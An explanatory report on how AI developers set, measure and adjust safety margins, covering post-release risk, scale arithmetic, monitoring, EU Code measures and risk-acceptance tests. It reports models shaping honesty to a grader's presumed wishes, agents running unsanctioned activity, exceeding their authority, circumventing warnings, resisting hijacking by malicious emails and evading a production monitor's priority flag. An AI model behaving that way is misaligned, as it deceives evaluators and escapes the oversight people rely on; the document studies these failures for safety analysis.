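Both versions of the model kept fewer promises when they believed that leadership wanted honesty, and the effect was far stronger in the late version. A model that put its developer first would have kept more. The team found a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify official reports. Across 14 coding tests, the model's beliefs about the grader's trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, also had more influence later in training. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed the model's behaviour much less.

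The late version's honesty depended largely on a belief about what earned a high score, so someone who saw only the 9% figure would overestimate how honest it was. That belief may be wrong in ordinary use, where there may be no grader at all. Punishing a broken promise might not solve the problem, because the model could learn that this particular kind of test rewards honesty and behave as before elsewhere.

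The experiment is limited as evidence about released models because o3 is an old model, the versions studied had no safety training, and the increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, but a developer could not confirm this from good scores alone. It would need tests in which the grader's wishes conflict with the developer's and the model does not recognise the conflict as a test.

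### Noticing harm in time

The last premise is that someone would catch a harmful action before it became a catastrophe. In July, AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that missing monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents at AISI and several AI companies.

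Anthropic took longer to find one of its own cases. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth from January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar or worse severity. The larger search is good evidence that such incidents were rare in the material it covered, but a delay of about seven months would be far too long if a model had done something irreversible. Anthropic's analysis also found that one of the company's own monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents.

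Outside reviewers also doubted Anthropic's monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

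METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's agreement that risk was low is useful, but it gives little assurance about later, more capable models.

In the earlier illustration, the chance of harm was 2 in 10,000. Suppose a new model has the same 2% chance of a dangerous tendency, but the chance that it could do grave harm rises from 5% to 80%. Suppose also that it is better at avoiding notice, so the chance that nobody stops it rises from 20% to 50%:

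0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.008

The risk is now 80 in 10,000, 40 times the original figure, although the model is no more likely to have a dangerous tendency. To return to the original risk through better alignment alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of such a tendency from 2% to 0.05%. It would also need evidence precise enough to support the lower figure, and evaluation awareness makes that evidence harder to obtain.

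Containment is often a more practical way to recover the margin, since a model without internet access cannot attack strangers online, whatever its motives. UK AISI drew a similar lesson from what happened in July. It now requires a justification for giving a test internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. But customers often want agents because they can browse, write code and use real accounts, so a developer cannot cut off all that access without making the product much less useful.

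## What changes after release and how margins are adjusted

A developer measures the safety margin before launch, based on the users, tools and attacks it expects. Those conditions change afterwards, so the margin can shrink even if the model's weights stay the same.

### How an unchanged model becomes riskier

The table lists six common changes and the margin each one reduces first. A smaller capability or safeguard margin usually means a smaller risk margin too.

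| Change after release | Effect | Margin it reduces first |
|---|---|---|
| More users | More failures, and probably more attackers | Risk |
| New tools | The model can do things it could only advise on before | Capability |
| Longer tasks | More steps that can go wrong between human checks | Risk |
| Better prompting | Users bring out abilities that testers missed | Capability |
| New attacks | Requests get past filters that worked at launch | Safeguard |
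| Reliance by other systems | Each failure does more damage | Risk |

Better prompting and new tools often arrive together in a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, gives it tools and controls when a person has to step in. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that a good harness can turn even older, freely available models into powerful hacking tools. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database commands. A developer could therefore measure a model's abilities correctly with the tools available at the time and still underestimate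 what people would do with it a year later.

Reliance is easier to overlook because the model and its users' requests may not change. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to check their software for security holes. If the model always misses one type of hole, that hole stays open at all of them, whereas different tools would probably have missed different ones. Reliance also makes the model harder to withdraw, since all those companies would lose their checks on the same day.

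### The effect of scale

Safety tests usually measure a rate, such as failures per thousand requests. The amount of harm depends on the number of failures, which is the rate multiplied by the number of requests. If a model fails seriously once in 10 million requests and handles a billion requests a day, the number of serious failures is:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 a day

A model with one serious failure per 10 million requests would have one a day at 10 million requests a day, or 365 a year. At 1 billion requests a day, the same model would have 100 a day, or about 36,500 a year.

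Changes after release can have a large effect on a risk margin. Suppose one serious failure in a billion leads to a catastrophe, and the developer tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year.

| Requests a day | Serious failures a year | Chance of catastrophe a year | Margin below the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 365 | 1 in 2.7 million | 270-fold |
| 100 million | 3,650 | 1 in 270,000 | 27-fold |
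| 1 billion | 36,500 | 1 in 27,000 | 2.7-fold |

Growth in usage can also cancel out improvements in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 50,319 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, received 42 flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, compared with 66 for its predecessor. This is a 36% drop, but the total number of flags would still rise if usage grew by more than 57%. OpenAI warns that its own coding tasks do not directly measure how the model behaves with customers.

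Misuse does not always grow in proportion to requests. The few people who want to build a biological weapon may try the model in its first week, and another hundred million office workers would add hardly any such attempts. Failures with a common cause can grow much faster than usage. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can use it the same evening, and the average failure rate from before launch is a poor predictor of how many failures will result.

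Scale also gives the developer more evidence. By the rule for clean test records, a developer needs about 30 million requests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. No developer is likely to run that many realistic tests, but a service with a billion requests a day handles 30 million in about 43 minutes. The evidence is useful only if someone would notice a failure.

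### Dots: a new product on the same model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 29, it added an appendix to the model's safety report, known as the system card, to cover a new product, Dots. These are always-on agents that run on Astra. Each one has its own cloud computer and browser, works with the user's connected accounts and handles recurring jobs. It follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often delegates work to other agents. A new setting guides how long it works.

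Astra's launch tests could not fully cover this use. A chatbot mostly reads what its user gives it, whereas a Dot regularly opens messages from strangers, some of whom may try to hijack it with hidden instructions. OpenAI therefore ran more tests with the new harness and found no failures in four of them. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, assuming the trials are independent.

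| Test | Failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails mixed with ordinary ones | 0 in 16,600 emails | 0.02% |
| Malicious emails refined after each failed attempt | 0 in 2,638 attempts | 0.1% |
| Notifications that encouraged unjustified actions | 0 in 151 tasks | 2% |
| Explicit changes to what the agent was allowed to do | 0 in 17 cases | 16% |

These are good results, especially for email. But if a million Dots each received one malicious email a day, a failure rate of 0.02% would mean 200 successful attacks a day. The true rate could be far lower, but it could also be higher than the one in the table, because the 16,600 emails came from only 100 runs and attacks within a run may resemble each other. The test of explicit permission changes was much too small to support a claim about millions of users.

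OpenAI also examined what happens when an agent keeps working, and extra time alone made little difference. Astra tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with a simulated time budget of four minutes and in 15.0% with a budget of a year, although OpenAI cautions that the model may have engaged less with the task in the longer setting.

The number of tasks mattered more. In another test, a Dot did an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task. Its authority often changed along the way without anyone telling it directly, so it had to work out the limits from business records and earlier decisions. It exceeded its authority in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, as moderate and saw no severe breaches. Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget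 improved the result in the longer chain.

If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 1.3% per task:

1 − (1 − 0.086)^(1/7) ≈ 0.013

If the risk per task stayed constant at 1.3%, the chance of at least one violation over twelve tasks would be about 14%. The observed 19.7% is higher, so the risk per task may grow as the agent accumulates history, though the difference could be chance. Even at the constant rate, an agent would have about a 72% chance of at least one violation over 100 consecutive tasks. Ordinary work probably has clearer limits than the test, but an always-on agent can reach 100 tasks quickly.

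Human testers found weaknesses that OpenAI had not fully fixed by launch. The company considered the launch appropriate because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, along with very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. That argument is reasonable at launch, but it weakens once an attacker works out a reliable method and shares it, so someone has to keep checking whether the attacks are still difficult.

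OpenAI treated Dots, a new product, as a new safety decision. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the safeguards for Dots separately, although Astra had already passed. In a September 9 update to the card, the company had warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Many small misuses

Some harm does not show up in tests of a single model, however carefully the developer runs them. Testers usually ask whether a model gives an attacker a dangerous new ability. But a model can also cause harm by making an existing crime cheaper to commit, so that more people commit it more often.

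In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a case of this in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reports a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers were combining software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The main tool was Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and they cost little to run.

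The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

A known type of attack can do more harm in total if it becomes cheaper to attempt. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success and a success is worth $5,000 to the attacker, so each attempt is worth $50 on average. If an attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses money. If an agent can make the attempt for $5, it is worth attacking every vulnerable organisation, including small ones that nobody bothered with before. A capability threshold based on new types of attack would not detect this change.

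Responsibility for harm also gets divided among developers. If 100,000 extra attacks a year cost victims $50,000 each, the total is $5 billion, or $500 million per model if the attackers use ten models equally. Every developer could correctly report that its model was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. No developer would see the whole pattern, because attacks with downloaded models don't appear in its records and resold access can look like ordinary customer traffic.

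Public agencies are better placed to see the total, but they may see it late. The NCSC published its annual review on November 3, three weeks before it reported a rise since September. At the time of the review, officials could cite a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements are about somewhat different things, since attackers were mostly using old weaknesses. Even so, a developer that waits for national figures before tightening its safeguards could be months behind the attackers.

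The reassuring part of the NCSC's account may not last either. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range, which had no planted flaws for them to find. Good basic security protects against known weaknesses, but much less against a model that can find new ones.

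### Noticing that a margin has shrunk

A developer that receives a billion requests a day cannot read them all. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 harmless request in 10,000, it produces about 100,000 false alarms a day. If the model has 100 serious failures a day and the monitor catches every one, about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each reviewer can check 200 alarms a day, the developer would need about 500 reviewers. It therefore has to rank alarms automatically, and a serious case that the monitor caught can still be ranked too low for anyone to review.

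OpenAI found signs of this problem with Dots. It extended Astra's monitoring for misaligned behaviour to Dots, and that system pages the security team only for cases it gives the highest priority. In tests of monitor evasion, the model sometimes avoided that priority. It almost never evaded a more sensitive monitor, which OpenAI had built for the test environment and which had access to the model's full record of reasoning and actions. That record contained the evidence needed to catch the model, but the production system did not always give it the highest priority.

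Measure 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice* covers monitoring after release. Its examples include user feedback, bug bounties, and searches of public forums and collections of known malware. Developers must also normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can test whether a new prompting method or tool has raised the model's abilities since launch. The developer generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

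Monitoring needs triggers, events that oblige the developer to look at the risk again. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, user access, the computation a model uses to answer, or its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). If the conditions that support the original safety argument no longer hold, Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report and Measure 1.2 requires a full new assessment. A developer that launched a product like Dots would have reason to retest on several of these grounds.

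Anthropic's triggers depend more on new models. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also does so within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Neither trigger mentions new tools or growth in users. If an older model's user base grew tenfold, Anthropic could therefore wait up to six months, until the next regular report, to reassess it, though it could also choose to do so sooner.

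A developer could also reassess the risk each time daily requests grow tenfold. In the earlier example, the first review would come when the margin had fallen from 270-fold to 27-fold, and the second when it reached 2.7-fold. The developer would have time to improve the safeguards after the first review, but might not after the second.

### Tightening a margin

Measure 4.2 of the Code requires a developer to act if a risk is no longer acceptable, or if the developer can reasonably foresee that it soon won't be. The developer can add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw the model. The table gives rough times for these measures when the model runs on the developer's own servers, and shows why most of the measures fail once the weights are public.

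| Action | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an account or switch off a tool | Hours | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Add a restriction to the model's instructions | Hours | Users can delete it |
| Make an existing filter stricter | Hours | Users can remove it |
| Retrain and test a filter | Days or longer | Users can remove it |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Old copies stay in use |
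| Withdraw the model | Hours | Copies stay in use |

The quick measures are mostly crude. A stricter filter blocks more harmless requests, and switching off web access stops useful agents as well as hijacked ones. But these measures give developers time to make a more precise repair. Anthropic's 2024 plan for new jailbreaks included both. The company would retrain its filters on the new attack and test them, and if it could not repair the weakness immediately, it would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

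A developer can also pause use of a model. When OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for Astra inside the company, it stopped any work with the model that did not comply until the teams responsible had fixed the problem. That was easier before launch than it would be now that paying customers have built their work around the model. Keeping an older, less capable model ready to take over makes withdrawal more realistic. Without a replacement, arguments over whether to withdraw the model may delay a step that should take hours by weeks.

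The Code also lists licence changes, which may influence companies that use published weights but will not stop a criminal. With open weights, the developer has to make any useful adjustment before publication. Measure 5.1 gives the example of first offering the model only through the developer's servers, so that the developer can learn from real use while it can still reverse the decision.

### When loosening is justified

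Developers should sometimes reduce a safety margin. A filter may block thousands of harmless requests to prevent an attack that no longer works, or a later safeguard may have made an earlier one redundant. Before reducing the margin, the developer should have new evidence that the risk is lower than it thought, even if the old rule has become burdensome.

Anthropic says it will strive not to make the public safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

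The Code exempts developers from its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

A quiet period is weaker evidence than it looks. If a developer's monitoring would catch 90% of serious misuse, six months without a case makes more than one unlikely. If it would catch only 20%, the developer could have missed 13 cases and still have about a 5% chance of seeing none:

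0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

If a developer has reduced its monitoring, a lack of detected incidents does not show that the risk is lower, so it is not a good reason to relax the developer's filters.

Cost can also be a legitimate reason to drop a safeguard. ISO and IEC include cost effectiveness among the considerations that determine tolerable risk. But a company that drops a safeguard because of its cost is accepting more risk in return for a benefit, and it should say so. A company's claim that the old rule was aimed at the wrong danger is harder to judge. The company may be right, but it could often have made the same argument when it wrote the rule. The relevant questions are then what the company has learned since, and whether another rule covers the danger it has left out.

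In May 2025, Anthropic changed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft of the model's weights. It also said that the danger at its lower threshold for automated research was mainly sabotage by the models themselves, which generally did not require anyone to steal the weights.

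Both arguments rightly address how harm would happen. But Anthropic cited no new finding that its staff were less likely or less able to steal a model. Only seven months earlier, it had clarified which attackers the standard covered, and it could have made most of the same case then. Anthropic did not give cost as a reason, but defending a model against the people who build it is expensive and slows their work, and the change came eight days before the standard first applied to a released model. The change therefore fails the test as a response to new evidence, though it may have been a sensible correction.

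The reasons for the exclusion have also become less convincing since 2025. They suited a model whose main danger was that it could help many amateurs. A single stolen copy is more dangerous if the model can find unknown software flaws or speed up a rival state's AI research. For models at its current threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against even malicious employees with the highest level of access. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, which is a strong reason to revisit the exclusion.

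Anthropic's May 26, 2026 change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to judge because the only explanation in the changelog is the phrase "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

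The related threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state programme's weapons development. The current version is stricter in that it applies to teams smaller than a state programme, but looser in that the model must replace the team's missing expert. A model that doubled a team's chance of success but still left it needing to recruit the specialist might have crossed the 2025 threshold but not the current one. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the May revision does not account for all of the difference.

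A threshold that describes the danger more accurately is an improvement, and nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that cost was the motive. But the company cited no evidence and did not say whether it expected the new wording to cover more or fewer models. It published a marked-up copy of this revision, so readers can see which words changed. To apply the test, they would also need to know how recent models compared with the old and new wording. The change would be of little concern if every model stayed on the same side of the threshold, but it would need a much fuller explanation if it moved a model to just below the threshold.

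OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 has the weakest support of the three. The company's reason was that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm that it had written itself. This does not show that its models had become less persuasive or that people had become harder to manipulate. The definition also works poorly for harm that builds up gradually, for the same reason that a limit on single attacks misses a rise in cheap cybercrime.

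OpenAI could argue that a capability threshold is the wrong tool for such a gradual harm. A test can measure how often a model changes someone's mind in one conversation, but it cannot easily measure how a hundred million conversations affect an election. This would be a good reason to replace the threshold with monitoring across many users and to publish the findings. OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The European code requires developers to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, however they define severe harm.

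## When the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer can have an accurate, up-to-date estimate of the residual risk and still not know whether to accept it. ISO/IEC's guide leaves the acceptable level to society's values, and the EU Code leaves it mostly to the developer. A developer could apply at least five tests, and a model can pass some and fail others.

### Five tests

Under a fixed limit, the developer or a regulator sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, and the developer does not release any model whose estimated risk is above it.

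Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the developer has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. A safeguard that costs slightly more than it saves is therefore still compulsory. English courts have read "reasonably practicable" this way since a 1949 case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed.

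A benefit test compares expected harm with expected good, so a very useful model can acceptably carry more risk than a trivial one. In 2018, Google promised to go ahead with a risky application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a very vague limit, since much depends on how Google applies it.

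A marginal-risk test measures only what a release adds to the danger from existing models. If criminals have an equally good alternative, the added risk may be small even when the total risk is large.

Under a strict precautionary principle, a developer delays a release that could cause severe and irreversible harm until it has good evidence that the harm will not happen. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a milder version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The weakness of the strict version is that a developer can almost never rule out a disaster completely, and waiting has drawbacks too.

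### One model under all five tests

Suppose a company has finished a model that will run on its own servers. All the figures here are invented:

- The chance of severe harm is 1 in 20,000 a year, including an allowance for errors in the analysis. The company's limit is 1 in 10,000.
- Severe harm means 10,000 deaths, which the company values at $100 billion. The expected harm is therefore $5 million a year.
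- The model would bring society $500 million a year in benefits that existing models cannot provide.
- Stricter identity checks would cost $1 million a year and halve the risk.
- Rivals sell similar models, and four fifths of the risk would exist without this one.
- Outside reviewers cannot rule out that the model hid a dangerous ability during testing.

| Test | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
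| Fixed limit | 1 in 20,000 against 1 in 10,000 | Release |
| ALARP | $1 million for checks that prevent $2.5 million of expected harm | Add the checks, then release |
| Benefits | $500 million against $5 million | Release |
| Marginal risk | 1 in 100,000 added, against the same limit | Release |
| Precaution | The reviewers' doubt is unresolved | Wait, or give access to a small group |

ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is the most useful test here. A company that checked only whether its risk was below its limit would have no reason to add the identity checks, even though they are worth more than they cost. If the checks cost $50 million, or 20 times the harm they prevent, the company could skip them under ALARP.

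The results differ more if the estimated risk rises to 1 in 5,000. The model now exceeds the fixed limit. It still passes the benefit test, because the expected harm is $20 million and the benefits are $500 million, and its added risk of 1 in 25,000 is within the limit for added risk. A company that can choose its test after seeing the estimate could release the model in both cases, so it matters that the company names its test beforehand.

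Regulators can also combine tests. In the UK nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two figures, operators have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This arrangement suits AI fairly well, because it sets a limit that no benefit can justify exceeding and still pushes developers to reduce risks that fall below it.

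### The case for a number

A company under pressure to launch can reinterpret a word like "acceptable" more easily than a number. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk limit discourages motivated reasoning about how much danger is acceptable and makes companies more likely to act on their own risk estimates. It also helps companies spend money on safety consistently across different dangers. Because a limit specifies a result, engineers can still replace a poor safeguard with a better one.

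How often a given failure rate leads to a failure depends on how much the system is used. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at that rate would average one such failure every 20 years. For a model that handles a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years is one in 3.65 quadrillion requests, which no test could check directly.

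AI companies cannot simply adopt the nuclear figures, which cover the risk that one plant poses to one person. If 8 billion people each faced a "broadly acceptable" annual risk of death of 1 in a million, about 8,000 would die each year on average. A limit for frontier AI also has to account for the chance that very many people die at once.

Koessler and colleagues are cautious about using such limits now because they regard estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. They also warn that a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Setting a limit also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. They therefore advise companies to define risk limits but use them mainly to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A risk limit should inform the release decision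 but not determine it alone.

A developer could derive a threshold from a limit like this. Suppose it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack with the model's help. It expects 20 people a year to try, and its safeguards let 1 in 1,000 of them through. If p is the chance that someone with full access to the model succeeds, then:

20 × 0.001 × p = 0.0001, so p = 0.005

The developer would need stronger safeguards once the model gave an attacker more than a 1 in 200 chance of success. If 200 people tried, the threshold would fall to 1 in 2,000. The guess about the number of attackers matters as much as the testing, and writing down the calculation lets outsiders see that guess and dispute it.

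In practice, risk estimates can span too wide a range for a limit to settle whether the risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviews the figures Anthropic published in August 2026 for new biological weapons made by well-resourced groups. Anthropic put the chance that each group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes, at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these ranges give for ten groups. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 per decade, the low end would be one-twentieth of the limit and the high end 20 times the limit. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end may be too low, particularly for accidental release. Anthropic's separate estimates for each step don't resolve that disagreement, but readers can use them to see which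 step he disputes.

### How far frameworks state a limit

Stelling and colleagues looked for stated limits when they scored 12 company frameworks in December 2025. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. A company could score well on risk tolerance without giving a number if it gave a clear description, such as a scenario it would not accept. Every company still scored below 25% on this measure. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

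The low overall scores may understate the problem, because companies have much less good practice to copy from one another in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance, than in governance. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% in governance. Stelling and colleagues note that a company with no stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. Outsiders then have trouble challenging that tolerance or noticing if it loosens.

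These scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so a company that left a strict internal limit out of its framework would have scored no better than a company with no limit. The evaluation predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, which did not add a number. The rewritten framework's standard for the industry is a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

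### The argument from marginal risk

In a competitive industry, a developer may accept more risk than it would like on the grounds that holding back would achieve nothing. This argument has three premises: other companies will release similar models anyway, holding back would not lower the total risk, and a careful developer does good by staying at the frontier.

The premise that others will release similar models is weakest for the company that is ahead, because its model has no substitute until a rival catches up. The leader may also help rivals catch up. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic conceded that other developers can train on its models' answers, work out its methods by studying those models, and raise more money because it has shown that AI sells. If a company's releases speed up rival models, it cannot fairly assume that those models would have arrived just as soon without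 it.

The leading developer's lead is short. UK AISI estimates that even open models are only four to seven months behind at hacking. If rivals will create a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year starting six months from now, whatever the leader does, then releasing now adds roughly six months of that risk, or 1 in 20,000. The leader is therefore responsible for less risk than if no rivals were catching up. But defenders need those same months to prepare, so the early period may be the most dangerous.

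Whether abstaining would lower the total depends on where the customers go. Let s be the share of a model's use that would move to a rival, and r the rival's risk for the same amount of use, as a multiple of the first developer's. Abstaining lowers the total risk only if:

s × r < 1

If half the use moves to a rival model that is 1.5 times as risky, the product is 0.75, so withholding the model removes a quarter of the risk it would have caused. If the rival model is three times as risky, the product is 1.5, and withholding the model increases the risk. The premise can therefore be true, but a company will be tempted to overestimate both the share of use that would move and the rival model's relative risk. The premise is also more plausible for misuse than for harmful actions by the models themselves. A poisoner needs only one model, whereas a model that sabotages research inside one company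 adds to the danger from a rival's model.

Amodei makes the fullest case that a careful developer can do good. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy safety methods and responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Anthropic adds that a company at the frontier can make safeguards cheap enough for others to adopt and can advise governments with more authority.

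Some of this has happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But Amodei admits to "a real tension", because the race works best for the leading company and being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, almost any release helps a company stay at the frontier, so this benefit could justify almost any risk. Anthropic partly answers this by denying that its position is worth preserving "at all costs", but it does not specify a limit.

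Mowshowitz accepts that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. The marginal-risk argument can show only that the company is better than the alternatives.

### How small risks add up

Suppose ten developers each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

If one of the ten developers withdraws, the total risk falls only from nearly 10% to about 8.6%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small and that most of the danger would remain without it, but the world still faces the combined risk. To keep the total at 1%, each would have to keep its own risk to about 0.1%.

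The total would be lower if the ten risks overlapped, for example because the same flaw would cause a disaster at every company. If they overlapped completely, the total would stay at 1%. But developers use different safeguards, staff and training runs, so some of their failures will be separate.

Comparing a release with rivals' models can also raise the level of risk that developers accept. If each release may be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, ten releases that use the full allowance raise the accepted risk by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, without breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. A marginal-risk test is therefore safer if someone also sets an industry-wide limit, which no single developer can do.

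### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. This implied it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 24, 2026, dropped the promise and separated what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

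Anthropic justifies this as a collective-action problem, in which no company acting alone can produce the result that all of them would prefer. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

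Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act. Politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later levels could require, and the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

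When a model reaches the threshold for automated research, the industry-wide recommendation is to protect its weights well enough to stop top-tier states from stealing them. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research but does not promise to meet that standard.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic rarely has clear evidence about what its rivals are building in secret, and it concedes that it will often not know whether the conditions apply.

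Risk Reports now serve much of the purpose of the old promise. Anthropic has to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it also has to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report in which marginal risk plays a major role, so making the argument openly adds a burden for the company, although its executives first decide how large that role was.

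Anthropic did not need that argument in its February 2026 report, because it judged the risk from each of its main threats to be low. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", mainly because staying in business let it do useful things later. It added that its effect in speeding up other developers was hard to analyse and could qualify the finding of low risk. In its August report, Anthropic again found that the benefits outweighed the risks. "They would think that," Mowshowitz wrote, arguing that the company cannot be objective about itself. He also noted that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR did review parts of it, subject to Anthropic's veto.

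Anthropic's current description of its old policy as having applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" is not quite accurate. GovAI points out that the 2023 version already had a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people believed the old promise was stronger than it was, and Anthropic did not correct them.

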